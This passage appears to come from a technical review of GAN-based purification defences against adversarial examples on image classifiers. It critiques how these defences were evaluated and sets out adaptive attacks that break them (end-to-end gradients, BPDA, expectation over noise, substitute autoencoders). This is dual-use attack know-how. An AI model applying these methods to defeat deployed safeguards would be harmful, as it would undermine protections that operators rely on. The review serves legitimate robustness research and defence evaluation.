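On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack made the classifier wrong on 99.7% of images. After purification, the classifier did only about two points worse on the attacked images than on purified clean ones. But the attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and Shen and colleagues ran it with no required margin ($\kappa=0$). The resulting images lie almost on the classifier's decision boundary, and many small changes to them would restore the right label. Shen and colleagues also warn that attacked images have to be stored as floating-point numbers, because rounding them to 256 brightness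 levels badly degrades them, even though it moves each value by at most half a grey level. If rounding is enough to defeat some of the attacks, the purifier's success against them is weak evidence that it has learned the data manifold.

On MNIST, the two attacks that change few pixels left errors of 38.6% and 27.0% after purification, while the other five left less than 3%. The purifier was trained only on FGSM images, in which nearly every pixel changes by the same small amount, so its training included no images with large changes to only a few pixels. The same two attacks left the highest errors on CIFAR-10. The pattern is weaker on ImageNet, where the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack was among the least effective after purification.

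Error also rose when the perturbation was larger than the one used in training. The MNIST purifier was trained at 0.3, and its FGSM error was 0.8% at 0.1, 2.8% at 0.3 and 21.0% at 0.4. The CIFAR-10 purifier was trained at 0.1, and its error was 26.4% at 0.1, 45.2% at 0.2 and 63.4% at 0.4. Perturbation size made much less difference on ImageNet, where the error was 38.0% at four grey levels and 42.4% at sixteen. None of the FGSM tests on CIFAR-10 used the budget of 8/255 that later became standard, so their results are not directly comparable with modern robust accuracies.

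In the ImageNet tests, the purifier worked on images of 256 by 256 pixels, while the classifiers expected 224 or 299 pixels a side, so Shen and colleagues resized images between the two. Resizing can itself disrupt a finely tuned perturbation, and the paper has no control that resizes the images without purifying them.

Shen and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the attacker has the classifier. They computed all seven attacks on the classifier alone, so the attacks are static. They released their code and invited others to break the defence. Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner attacked the purifier and classifier together.

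Shen and colleagues report no run with the GAN loss set to zero, so they did not test whether that loss reduces the error rate. Their explanation of the squared-error term gives a reason to expect that such a run would do well, because it describes a perturbation as a special kind of noise and predicts that the usual denoising loss will remove it satisfactorily. A plain denoiser trained on the same FGSM pairs might have produced much of what the table reports.

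### AutoGAN

Unlike APE-GAN, AutoGAN (Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov, 2018) keeps its discriminator after training and uses it as the classifier. AutoGAN is also designed to train without attacked images, since a defender may not know which attack to expect.

AutoGAN is based on the idea that adversarial examples come from gaps in the data manifold. Where a class has few training points, every classifier that tries to keep the same distance from both classes will place its boundary too far into the gap. These classifiers then all mislabel points in the gap, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. Adversarial training adds points to the gaps, whereas AutoGAN is supposed to move the existing data so that the classes become easier to separate.

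An autoencoder acts as the generator and receives a digit as input. The discriminator has twice as many labels as there are classes. Lindqvist and colleagues used only the threes and sevens of MNIST, which gives four labels: real three, real seven, generated three and generated seven. At test time an image passes through the autoencoder, and the discriminator then outputs four probabilities, which the defence adds up by digit:

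$$P(\text{three})=P(\text{real three})+P(\text{generated three}).$$

The class labels train the discriminator on which digit an image shows as well as whether it looks real. This partly addresses a weakness of the ordinary GAN loss, under which a purifier that swaps threes and sevens can still get a perfect score.

AutoGAN's headline result is 89% accuracy under FGSM, against 1% for the comparison method. (The results section gives 87% for what seems to be the same comparison.) The comparison method trains a classifier on FGSM images, but the training perturbation in this test was zero, so the 1% is the accuracy of an ordinary undefended classifier. Lindqvist and colleagues also report margins of up to 25 points over classifiers that did train on FGSM images, when the perturbation sizes in training and testing differed. With random Gaussian noise instead of an attack, AutoGAN was up to 49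 points more accurate than an ordinary classifier of the same architecture.

An accuracy of 89% is less impressive with two digits than it would be with ten classes, because guessing between two gives 50%. Lindqvist and colleagues also measured accuracy on attacked test images throughout training and reported the best value within 50 epochs. This favours the defence, because a real defender would not have those images to choose when to stop training.

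Lindqvist and colleagues tested AutoGAN with a static attack. They used a standard attack library to compute FGSM images on the discriminator, then passed those images through the autoencoder before feeding them to the discriminator. They argue that this setup makes AutoGAN safer because an attacker can access the discriminator but not the autoencoder. They don't explain why an attacker who has obtained the discriminator could not also obtain the autoencoder.

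The doubled labels may also have weakened the attack. FGSM raises the loss on the correct label. If that label was "real three", the attack could raise the loss by moving probability to "generated three", which would leave the sum for the digit three, and therefore the output, unchanged. Lindqvist and colleagues do not state whether they computed the loss on the four labels or on the two sums, so it is unclear how much this matters.

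Lindqvist and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of each part of AutoGAN in one experiment. They trained the system as before, then replaced its discriminator with an ordinary two-class classifier trained on the autoencoder's outputs. With this classifier, accuracy under FGSM was 50% at perturbation sizes of 0.1 and 0.2, 1% at 0.3 and 3% at 0.4. They concluded that both networks are necessary.

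This result is evidence that the autoencoder was a poor purifier. A two-class classifier that is right 1% of the time does far worse than guessing, so the perturbation must have passed through the autoencoder almost intact. The 89% result depended on pairing this autoencoder with this discriminator, and training against a discriminator did not by itself produce an autoencoder that protects another classifier. The experiment does not test the GAN loss, because the autoencoder had still been trained against the discriminator.

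Unperturbed digits looked the same after passing through the autoencoder, but Lindqvist and colleagues remark that the outputs for perturbed digits do not always look like MNIST images. In one example, with perturbation sizes of 0.15 in training and 0.25 in testing, only the edges of the digits seem to remain. Lindqvist and colleagues interpret this as AutoGAN "enhancing" the manifold to make classification easier. A simpler reading is that these outputs are off the manifold. If so, the premise that a discriminator keeps the purifier's outputs looking natural failed here on perturbed digits, the inputs the defence is meant to handle, even though the system classified many of them correctly.

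### Searching the code space

APE-GAN and AutoGAN run each image through the autoencoder once. Another group of defences searches for a code whose decoded image resembles the input. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed in 2018, does this with an ordinary GAN generator $G$ that has no encoder. Given an input $x'$, it looks for

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x'\|_2^2$$

and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. If the generator can produce only natural images, the perturbation should drop out, because no code reproduces it.

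The search can stop at a poor match, so Defense-GAN starts it from several random codes and keeps the closest result. Lindqvist and colleagues object that the result then depends on chance, and that unlucky starting codes may leave it far from the nearest image on the manifold.

Huang, Tu and Xu proposed AE-GAN+sr in 2019. It trains an autoencoder with a GAN loss, encodes the input, and starts its search of the code space from the resulting code. A small perturbation often leaves this code close to the original input's, and the search then has a shorter distance to cover than it would from a random code.

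The discriminator has to constrain the decoder on more codes in a search-based design than in APE-GAN. APE-GAN's decoder receives only codes that its encoder produces, while a search can reach codes that never occurred in training. If the decoder turned some of those codes into unnatural images, it could reproduce the perturbation. A GAN loss that made every code decode to a natural image would prevent this, but it would not ensure that the image has the right class. The attacker can also manipulate the search's starting point by choosing the image that the encoder receives.

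### The Neural Representation Purifier

APE-GAN's trouble with sparse attacks suggests that a purifier depends heavily on the attack used to train it. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples* describes an autoencoder defence meant to reduce this dependence, so that the decoder can restore images from types of attack absent from training. Its discriminator, unusually, examines the encoder's code for information specific to the attack, such as its type, while the encoder learns to produce codes that reveal as little of this information as possible.

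Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, changed the training attack instead. Attacks that raise one classifier's loss often transfer poorly to others. In a preliminary experiment, Naseer and colleagues ran an iterative version of FGSM on one network and tested the images on another. With more steps, the attack fooled the second network less often and changed the internal activations less. A version with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, kept both effects strong. They concluded that an attack should target the activations directly.

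Their training attack takes a middle layer $\Phi$ of a VGG network, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and looks for the perturbation that most changes its activations:

$$\max_{x'}\;d\big(\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The attack used to train the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) first adds random noise, because the distance it tries to increase is zero for an unchanged image, which leaves no difference to enlarge. It then takes repeated gradient steps within the budget, as PGD does. The attack uses no class labels, so NRP could train on 25,000 unlabelled photographs.

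The purifier's loss has three terms:

$$1\cdot\big|\Phi(G(x'))-\Phi(x)\big|\;+\;0.01\cdot\|G(x')-x\|_2\;-\;0.005\cdot\log\sigma\big(C(G(x'))-C(x)\big).$$

The feature loss is the average difference in VGG activations between the purified image and the original. It resembles the VAE-GAN's hidden-layer distance but uses a fixed network instead of the discriminator. The feature loss has a weight of 1, the pixel loss 0.01 and the GAN loss 0.005. In the GAN loss, $C$ is the discriminator's raw score and $\sigma$ maps the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. This "relativistic" loss falls as the purified image's score rises relative to the original's.

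Naseer and colleagues describe no step that compresses the image, so their purifier is not strictly an autoencoder. They left out the direct connection from input to output that restoration networks often have, because it could carry the perturbation through. They use the discriminator to restore fine texture, so that the system stays accurate on clean images. They do not present the discriminator as the source of the robustness.

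#### Tests with transferred attacks

Most of the tests used attacks computed on other classifiers, with a budget of 16/255. The protected classifier, a version of Inception-ResNet, had already been adversarially trained, so some of the robustness in these tests comes from that training rather than from the defences. Naseer and colleagues put several older defences, including APE-GAN, in front of it.

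The table gives the attack's success rate in percent, so lower is better. The DIM-TI attack varies the image while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation transfers better. ResNet-152 is a single network, and the ensemble consists of four networks. HGD is a denoiser trained using a classifier's internal activations, without a discriminator.

| Defence in front of the classifier | FGSM, from ResNet-152 | DIM-TI, from ResNet-152 | DIM-TI, from the ensemble |
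|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.1 | 47.7 | not given |
| JPEG compression | 24.0 | 50.8 | 83.4 |
| random resizing and padding | 8.6 | 50.4 | 81.4 |
| HGD | 3.6 | 51.8 | 82.6 |
| APE-GAN | 24.3 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| NRP | 3.4 | 17.8 | 31.9 |

Naseer and colleagues report the results without a defence separately, and the 12.1% is the error rate implied by an accuracy of 87.9%. If the test images were the same, as the matching budgets and attack settings suggest, APE-GAN roughly doubled the success rate of FGSM and slightly increased the success rate of DIM-TI from ResNet-152. Against FGSM, it did about as well as JPEG compression and much worse than random resizing, which uses no trained purifier. These were static attacks, the kind against which APE-GAN had originally appeared strong.

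HGD nearly matched NRP against FGSM, so a low error on this attack does not require a discriminator. NRP had a much lower error than HGD on the stronger attack. Naseer and colleagues report that the error fell from 82.6% to 31.9% in their abstract and from 79.8% in the text, but the best earlier defence in that column was APE-GAN, at 74.5%. APE-GAN and NRP both train with a discriminator, so the gap between them must come from something else, such as the training attack, the feature loss or the larger network.

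NRP also worked on tasks it had not been trained for. Against another transferred attack, it raised the same classifier's accuracy from 30.9% to 96.0%. It raised an object detector's score under attack from 8.1 to 50.3, compared with 59.9 on clean images. On clean images, NRP lowered classification accuracy by 2.2 points and the detection score by 5.5.

#### Tests with an informed attacker

Naseer and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the purifier, which the other two papers did not. In one test, the attacker knows the purifier's training data and method but not its parameters. The attacker trains a purifier with a different architecture in the same way, places it in front of ResNet-152, and uses DIM-TI to compute adversarial images against the combination. The attack uses BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but replaces its gradient with a simpler approximation.

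The resulting images succeeded on the protected Inception-ResNet 16.1% or 18.8% of the time, depending on the copy's architecture. The attack that ignored the purifier had succeeded 17.8% of the time, so knowing about the defence barely helped the attacker. NRP may be robust, or the attack may have been weak, since the perturbation had to transfer to both a different purifier and a different classifier after only ten steps. The attack also used BPDA, which is mainly meant for defences whose gradients are unavailable, but NRP is an ordinary network, so an attacker could compute its gradients exactly.

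In the other test, the attacker includes the purifier in a ten-step PGD attack that aims for a randomly chosen wrong class, again with BPDA. For this test, Naseer and colleagues made the defence random by adding noise to each input before purifying it. Accuracy on ImageNet under this attack was about 63%, compared with 0.7% for the undefended ResNet-152, and the defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.3% to about 73.5%. They give no result for the purifier without the noise under this attack, so the noise may account for much of the robustness. Attacks on random defences also normally average the gradient over many draws of the noise. The paper does not describe this step, so a better attack might lower the 63% considerably.

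#### What the ablation leaves out

In an ablation, Naseer and colleagues compared NRP with five variants under transferred attacks: one without the pixel loss, one without the feature loss, one with an ordinary GAN loss instead of the relativistic one, one trained on FGSM images, and one trained on images with Gaussian noise. Removing the pixel loss lowered accuracy only slightly, but without the feature loss the purifier did not converge to anything useful. Training on FGSM images worked better than training on Gaussian noise, but neither worked as well as training on images from the activation-based attack.

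None of the reported NRP variants was trained without a GAN loss, so the results don't establish whether adding one improves robustness. The purifier was less robust with the ordinary GAN loss than with the relativistic one, so the choice of GAN loss affects it. But the ordinary loss may have made the purifier worse than having no GAN loss, and a purifier trained on only the feature and pixel losses might have done as well as NRP.

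## Results when the attack accounts for the autoencoder

Purifiers fail far more often when the attacker computes the perturbation on the purifier and classifier together. Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN this way and succeeded on every image they tried. On MNIST, their perturbations were only 6% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. This contradicts the fourth premise, that an attacker who knows about the purifier cannot steer the reconstruction towards a wrong class.

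### Two networks in a row are one network

The problem was known three years before APE-GAN. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder without a discriminator to turn attacked MNIST digits back into the originals and to leave clean digits unchanged.

Attacks computed on four undefended classifiers made each of them misclassify at least 99.6% of the attacked images. With the autoencoder in front, the error rate fell to between 2.2% and 2.7% if the autoencoder had been trained on attacks against the same classifier, and to at most 9.2% if it had been trained on attacks against a different one. With a denoising autoencoder trained only on random noise, the error rate was between 4.9% and 11.5%.

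The error with APE-GAN was 2.2% on MNIST under L-BFGS, also a static attack. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differed and APE-GAN was trained on FGSM images. Still, an autoencoder can remove most static attacks on MNIST without a GAN loss.

Gu and Rigazio then attacked each autoencoder and its classifier as a single network. The average distortion needed to fool these combined networks was between 0.038 and 0.051, which was 41% to 60% lower than the 0.084 to 0.098 needed for the classifiers alone. (The paper defines distortion as a mean square, but the values make more sense as root mean squares. A mean square of 0.084 would be an L2 distance of about 8, roughly four times what Carlini and Wagner needed on MNIST.) The denoising autoencoder had the same weakness, so both purifiers stopped most static attacks but made the system easier to fool for an attacker who took them into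 account.

The combined network can be attacked because an attacker needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The chain rule gives this gradient for a purifier $G$ followed by a classifier $F$:

$$\nabla_x L\big(F(G(x)),y\big)=J_G(x)^\top\,\nabla_u L\big(F(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=G(x)} .$$

$J_G(x)$ is the matrix of the purifier's derivatives, which measure how much each output number changes when an input number changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the networks, computes the product. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack can therefore run on the purifier and classifier together as they do on a classifier alone.

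A small example shows how a purifier and classifier together can be easier to fool than the classifier alone. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image if one feature changes by 1 or another changes by 1.5. A static attacker chooses the first feature because it needs the smaller change. If the purifier shrinks changes in the first feature to a tenth and triples changes in the second, the static perturbation reaches the classifier as 0.1 and fails. But an adaptive attacker now needs to change the second feature by only 0.5, half the smallest change that would fool the classifier alone, because the purifier enlarges it to 1.5.

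Gu and Rigazio give a similar explanation. The autoencoder trains without information about the classification task, so its training does not penalise it for amplifying changes the classifier is sensitive to. They therefore dropped the purifier and trained the classifier with a penalty on how much each layer's output changes when its input does. This increased the distortion needed to fool the classifier by 8% to 27% compared with the ordinary classifiers.

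### The attack on APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner used the APE-GAN code that Shen and colleagues had released. They ran their own L2 attack with one change, which was to compute the class scores after purification:

$$\ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(G(x'))_i-Z(G(x'))_t,\;0\Big).$$

For each of the first 1,000 test images, the attack searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a randomly chosen wrong class $t$. It succeeded every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In an earlier test by Shen and colleagues, which computed the same kind of attack on the classifier alone, APE-GAN reduced the error on MNIST to 1.5%.

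APE-GAN raised the average L2 distance from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is 67%, but it started from a very small perturbation. If the perturbation were spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number would change by about 3.3 grey levels instead of about 2.0.

To find out why the defence failed, Carlini and Wagner measured how far attacked images were from their originals before and after purification. The average distance was 4.3 before and 5.8 after, so the purifier had moved the images further from the originals. In the examples they show, faint lines added by the attack became more pronounced after purification.

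These two distances are weaker evidence than the success rate. Carlini and Wagner do not state which dataset they used for them, and 4.3 matches neither of the average distortions they report. A purifier also reconstructs clean images imperfectly, which would account for part of the 5.8. The strengthened lines are more direct evidence that the purifier amplified the perturbation. The GAN loss could encourage this, since it favours full strokes over faint ones. But Carlini and Wagner did not attack a version of APE-GAN trained without the discriminator, so their results do not show whether it did.

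### MagNet with hidden parameters

MagNet uses autoencoders, trained without a discriminator, both to purify inputs and to detect attacked ones. Meng and Chen accepted that an attacker who knew all the parameters would defeat it, and found that such an attack succeeded against their purifier every time. They proposed instead to defend against an attacker who does not know the parameters. The defender would train several autoencoders and pick one at random for each input or session, keeping the choice secret like a cipher's key.

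A test on CIFAR-10 used eight autoencoders. Accuracy was about 0% when the attacker had computed the perturbation on the autoencoder in use, and above 90% when the attacker had used a different one. When the defender and the attacker each chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%. This is the result expected from chance alone, since the attacker picks the wrong autoencoder seven times in eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is about 81%.

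The test therefore depends on perturbations not transferring from one autoencoder to another, and the attack did little to make them transfer. Meng and Chen computed each perturbation on a single autoencoder and, as in the APE-GAN tests, required no margin ($\kappa=0$). They also removed the detectors, because the attack could not handle them.

Carlini and Wagner kept the parameters hidden but gave the attacker a better method. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for one perturbation that worked on all of them:

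$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(R_j(x'))_i-Z(R_j(x'))_t,\,-\kappa\Big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

Here $R_j$ are the attacker's purifiers, $D_j$ the scores of the attacker's detectors and $\tau_j$ the thresholds for rejection. The second term makes the classifier output class $t$ after every purifier, with a margin of $\kappa=1$. The third keeps every detector's score for the image below its threshold. The attacker's detectors were set to reject 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's, so an image that passed the attacker's detectors was likely to pass the defender's too. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and all CIFAR-10 images.

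The table compares the average L2 distance before and after each defence. The last row, from the same paper, is for a classifier trained on images with random Gaussian noise and used without a purifier.

| Defence | Attacker has the defence's parameters | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN (with a discriminator) | yes | 2.04 → 2.17 (+6%) | 0.43 → 0.72 (+67%) |
| MagNet (no discriminator) | no | 1.64 → 2.25 (+37%) | 0.30 → 0.45 (+50%) |
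| Gaussian noise in training (no purifier) | yes | 2.04 → 2.66 (+30%) | 0.56 → 0.66 (+18%) |

Carlini and Wagner summarise the gain from all the defences they tested as about 30%, but neither of APE-GAN's results is close to that. On MNIST, training the classifier on random noise increased the distance nearly five times as much as APE-GAN did, from the same starting point. On CIFAR-10, APE-GAN had the largest gain of the three defences.

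The table doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator. MagNet's attacker also had to get past detectors and make the perturbation transfer, both of which increase the distance. The purifiers had different architectures and training data, and the undefended distances differ between experiments. At most, the table rules out a large and consistent advantage for the purifier trained with a discriminator.

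### Defense-GAN

An attacker can easily compute gradients through APE-GAN and MagNet because each runs the image through a fixed network once. Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) instead searches for a code whose generated image is close to the input. Its generator is trained on clean images with a GAN loss and no reconstruction loss, so the defence depends on the discriminator more than APE-GAN does.

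For each input, Defense-GAN runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the best match. The paper reports MNIST accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% for four classifiers under FGSM, a randomised version of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, all with full knowledge of the defence. In the same tests, the paper's version of MagNet left accuracies between 2.1% and 19.1%.

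Samangouei and colleagues attributed part of this robustness to the search itself. Each step updates the code using the input and the previous code:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta\,\nabla_z\|G(z_k)-x\|_2^2 .$$

To compute an exact gradient, an attacker has to work back through all 200 steps of the search. The evidence offered that this helps the defence is that cutting the search to 25 steps lowered one classifier's accuracy under FGSM from 98.8% to 94.7%. But a shorter search also produces worse reconstructions. With another classifier, the same cut lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.6% to 92.7%, so the fall under attack may have little to do with the attacker's gradients.

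On FGSM images computed on another network, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 search steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, although accuracy on clean images kept rising. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop to long searches starting to reproduce the perturbation. A generator trained against a discriminator on only clean digits could therefore still produce images that contained part of an attack.

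#### Two re-evaluations

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, first asked what would happen if the search were perfect. They looked for an adversarial example among the generator's own outputs, by solving

$$\min_z\;\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ rewards a wrong label. This requires the gradient of the generator only once per step, so the attacker avoids the search altogether. The attack succeeded every time, with an average distortion 1.46 times that of the undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. Even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would therefore fail.

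The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its search is imperfect. Even when the generator could produce an image exactly, the search returned a slightly different one, and the perturbation often stopped working. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real system with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy to 55%.

A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reported an attack that fully broke Defense-GAN. The attack again searched the generator's outputs, but maximised the average classification error over 100 copies of each candidate image with random noise added. The resulting image stayed adversarial even when Defense-GAN's search returned a slightly different one. Under Athalye and colleagues' settings, accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images fell from 55% to 3%. With the original settings of 200 steps and ten starting codes, it fell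 to 5%.

The tests in both papers allowed fairly large perturbations of 0.0051 per pixel, an L2 distance of about 4.0, whereas an average distance of 1.45 was enough to fool the undefended classifier. Defense-GAN may therefore still help against smaller perturbations, despite the 3% result. But that result does show that the accuracies above 90% came from weak attacks, since the original Carlini-Wagner test had no size limit.

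Projecting images onto a learned manifold failed both with and without a discriminator. PixelDefend, a similar defence, uses a generative model trained without a discriminator to move images back towards the data manifold. Its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at the usual L-infinity budget, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with BPDA.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when an attacker can't use its gradients to find adversarial examples, even though those examples exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A larger change can still move the pixel to the next level and alter the label.

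Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can cause this, with a way round each:

- An operation such as rounding has no useful derivative. BPDA keeps the operation when running the system forwards and treats it as a smooth function when computing gradients. For a purifier whose output is close to its input, the simplest choice is to treat it as leaving the image unchanged.
- A defence makes random choices, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
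- A long computation, such as Defense-GAN's search, makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker searches over a different variable, such as the generator's code, to avoid computing gradients through the whole process.

Seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference in 2018 relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and Defense-GAN partially.

They also list signs that an attack has failed because of masking. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or an attack without access to the defence may do better than one with full access. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient descent misses. Allowing larger perturbations may not raise the success rate, or the attack may not reach 100% success even with no limit on the perturbation.

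At least two of these signs appear in the original Defense-GAN results. Under FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.3, accuracy on MNIST was between 95.6% and 98.9% when the attacker had full access, but between 88.4% and 93.6% when the attacker computed the same kind of attack on a substitute network. Samangouei and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with no limit on distance, but for only 100 steps, and it fooled at most 8.4% of images.

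APE-GAN consists of ordinary differentiable layers, so the standard attack defeated it without BPDA or any other special technique. Defense-GAN resisted attack for longer because its search procedure is hard to differentiate. The GAN loss does not itself make a defence hard to differentiate.

### What a credible test includes

A defence fails if any one attack works, so a defender has to show that none does. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask defenders to make specific claims that others can check, and preferably to release their code and trained parameters. The attacker should know at least the architecture and training method and be able to query the system. Limiting the attacker's computation to a few thousand steps is not a meaningful restriction.

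The attack must come after the designers have finalised the defence and must use what is known about it. If they change the defence in response, they need a new attack on the new version. For a purifier made of ordinary layers, the attack should compute exact gradients through the purifier and classifier together and run until it stops improving. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps in most of their tests, whereas the attacks on NRP used only ten.

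A test with several attacks should combine their results image by image, as AutoAttack does. Suppose one attack fools the system on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both leaves 0%.

Designers who test their defences with adaptive attacks often miss the attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A defence that withstands an automated set of attacks such as AutoAttack may therefore still not be robust. Adaptive attacks have since broken newer defences, including purifiers built on diffusion models, a newer kind of image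 generator. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as one in which adaptive attacks keep breaking new defences.

None of the re-evaluations of APE-GAN, MagNet or Defense-GAN compares purifiers trained with and without the GAN loss under the same adaptive attack, so they do not show how much the discriminator contributes to the defence.

### Attackers without full knowledge

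Defenders can argue, as Meng and Chen do for MagNet, that a real attacker may never see the purifier's parameters. This is somewhat persuasive, because a company can keep a trained network private and replace it often. An attacker who reuses perturbations computed on an undefended classifier will often fail against a purifier.

The attack on MagNet is strong evidence against relying on keeping the autoencoder secret. Carlini and Wagner's attacker did not have the defender's autoencoders and still succeeded on at least 99% of the images. A secret autoencoder is not like a secret cipher key, which an attacker can't learn about from a wrong key. Autoencoders trained on the same data for the same task behave similarly enough for one perturbation to fool most of them. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone claiming security against a partly informed attacker test attacks computed on a copy of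 the defence.

Hiding the autoencoders' parameters probably made the attack harder. The attacker had to train copies and use larger perturbations, although Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack to minimise them. Their attacker also had the classifier's parameters and knew how to train the autoencoders, so an attacker with less information might do worse.

But an attacker can defeat MagNet without knowing it is there. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed their attack on the undefended classifier and measured the perturbation by its L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This measure tends to favour large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. The resulting images easily bypassed MagNet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. APE-GAN's errors on MNIST were also highest under attacks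 that change few pixels, so a purifier can be vulnerable to a static attack because its designers tested it only on other kinds.

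## Whether a natural-looking reconstruction keeps the right class

The argument for a discriminator has four premises: perturbations push images off the data manifold, the discriminator keeps the purifier's outputs on it, each output keeps the class of its original, and an attacker cannot steer the purifier towards a wrong class. Small perturbations usually push images off the manifold, but an attacker can find some that don't. If the manifold consists of separate pieces, a continuous purifier that produces images on more than one piece must also produce some that are off the manifold. A discriminator that receives no labels can give a realistic 7 a high score even when the original was a 3. Adaptive attacks contradict the fourth premise.

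### Evidence that perturbations leave the manifold

For most image datasets, nobody knows exactly where the manifold is. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses a dataset made to have a known manifold. A program generates the images by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J, in 1,000 fonts, within fixed limits. An image is on the manifold if the program can produce it.

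One experiment used PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 to attack 1,000 test images. For each adversarial example, it then searched for the closest image the program could generate with the original's letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbations left the manifold nearly at right angles. That is ideal for a purifier, because moving the image to the nearest point on the manifold would undo the attack. However, a purifier does not know the original's letter or font, and the experiment does not show that the nearest image among all letters would be the right letter.

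Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. This is weaker evidence, because almost any change unrelated to the data would look perpendicular to that space. The images have 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would on average have about $\sqrt{1-50/784}\approx97\%$ of its length outside a 50-dimensional space.

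Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, also argue, for data in general, that a low-dimensional manifold in a high-dimensional space leaves an attacker many directions that lead off it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 of 3,072 dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class vary in about 3,060. The second figure may be too high, because they produced those images by altering random noise, which itself fills all 3,072 dimensions, until the network's confidence passed 90%. When the images assigned to a class vary in so many dimensions, nearly any image is close to one that the network confidently puts in another class, and most of the changes that would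 turn the first into the second move it off the manifold.

More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that the embeddings of attacked images vary more in directions where those of clean images rarely vary. This supports the premise for embeddings, though a purifier works on pixels.

An attacker limited to small perturbations has a good reason to leave the manifold of natural images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) restricted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 to stay either on or off a local approximation of the manifold. The off-manifold adversarial examples were much closer to the original image than the on-manifold ones, and only slightly further from it than those from an unrestricted attack. To turn a plane into a bird, the on-manifold attack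 recoloured the plane and shortened its wings.

### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

However, an attacker doesn't have to take the easiest route and can instead search for adversarial examples on the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The spheres are the data manifold, so an attack can stay exactly on it by rescaling the point to its original radius after every PGD step, which also guarantees that the true class never changes.

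One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that such errors have to be close whenever the error rate is above zero and the dimension is high. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

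$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10, a third of the gap between the spheres. The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator and is close to most points.

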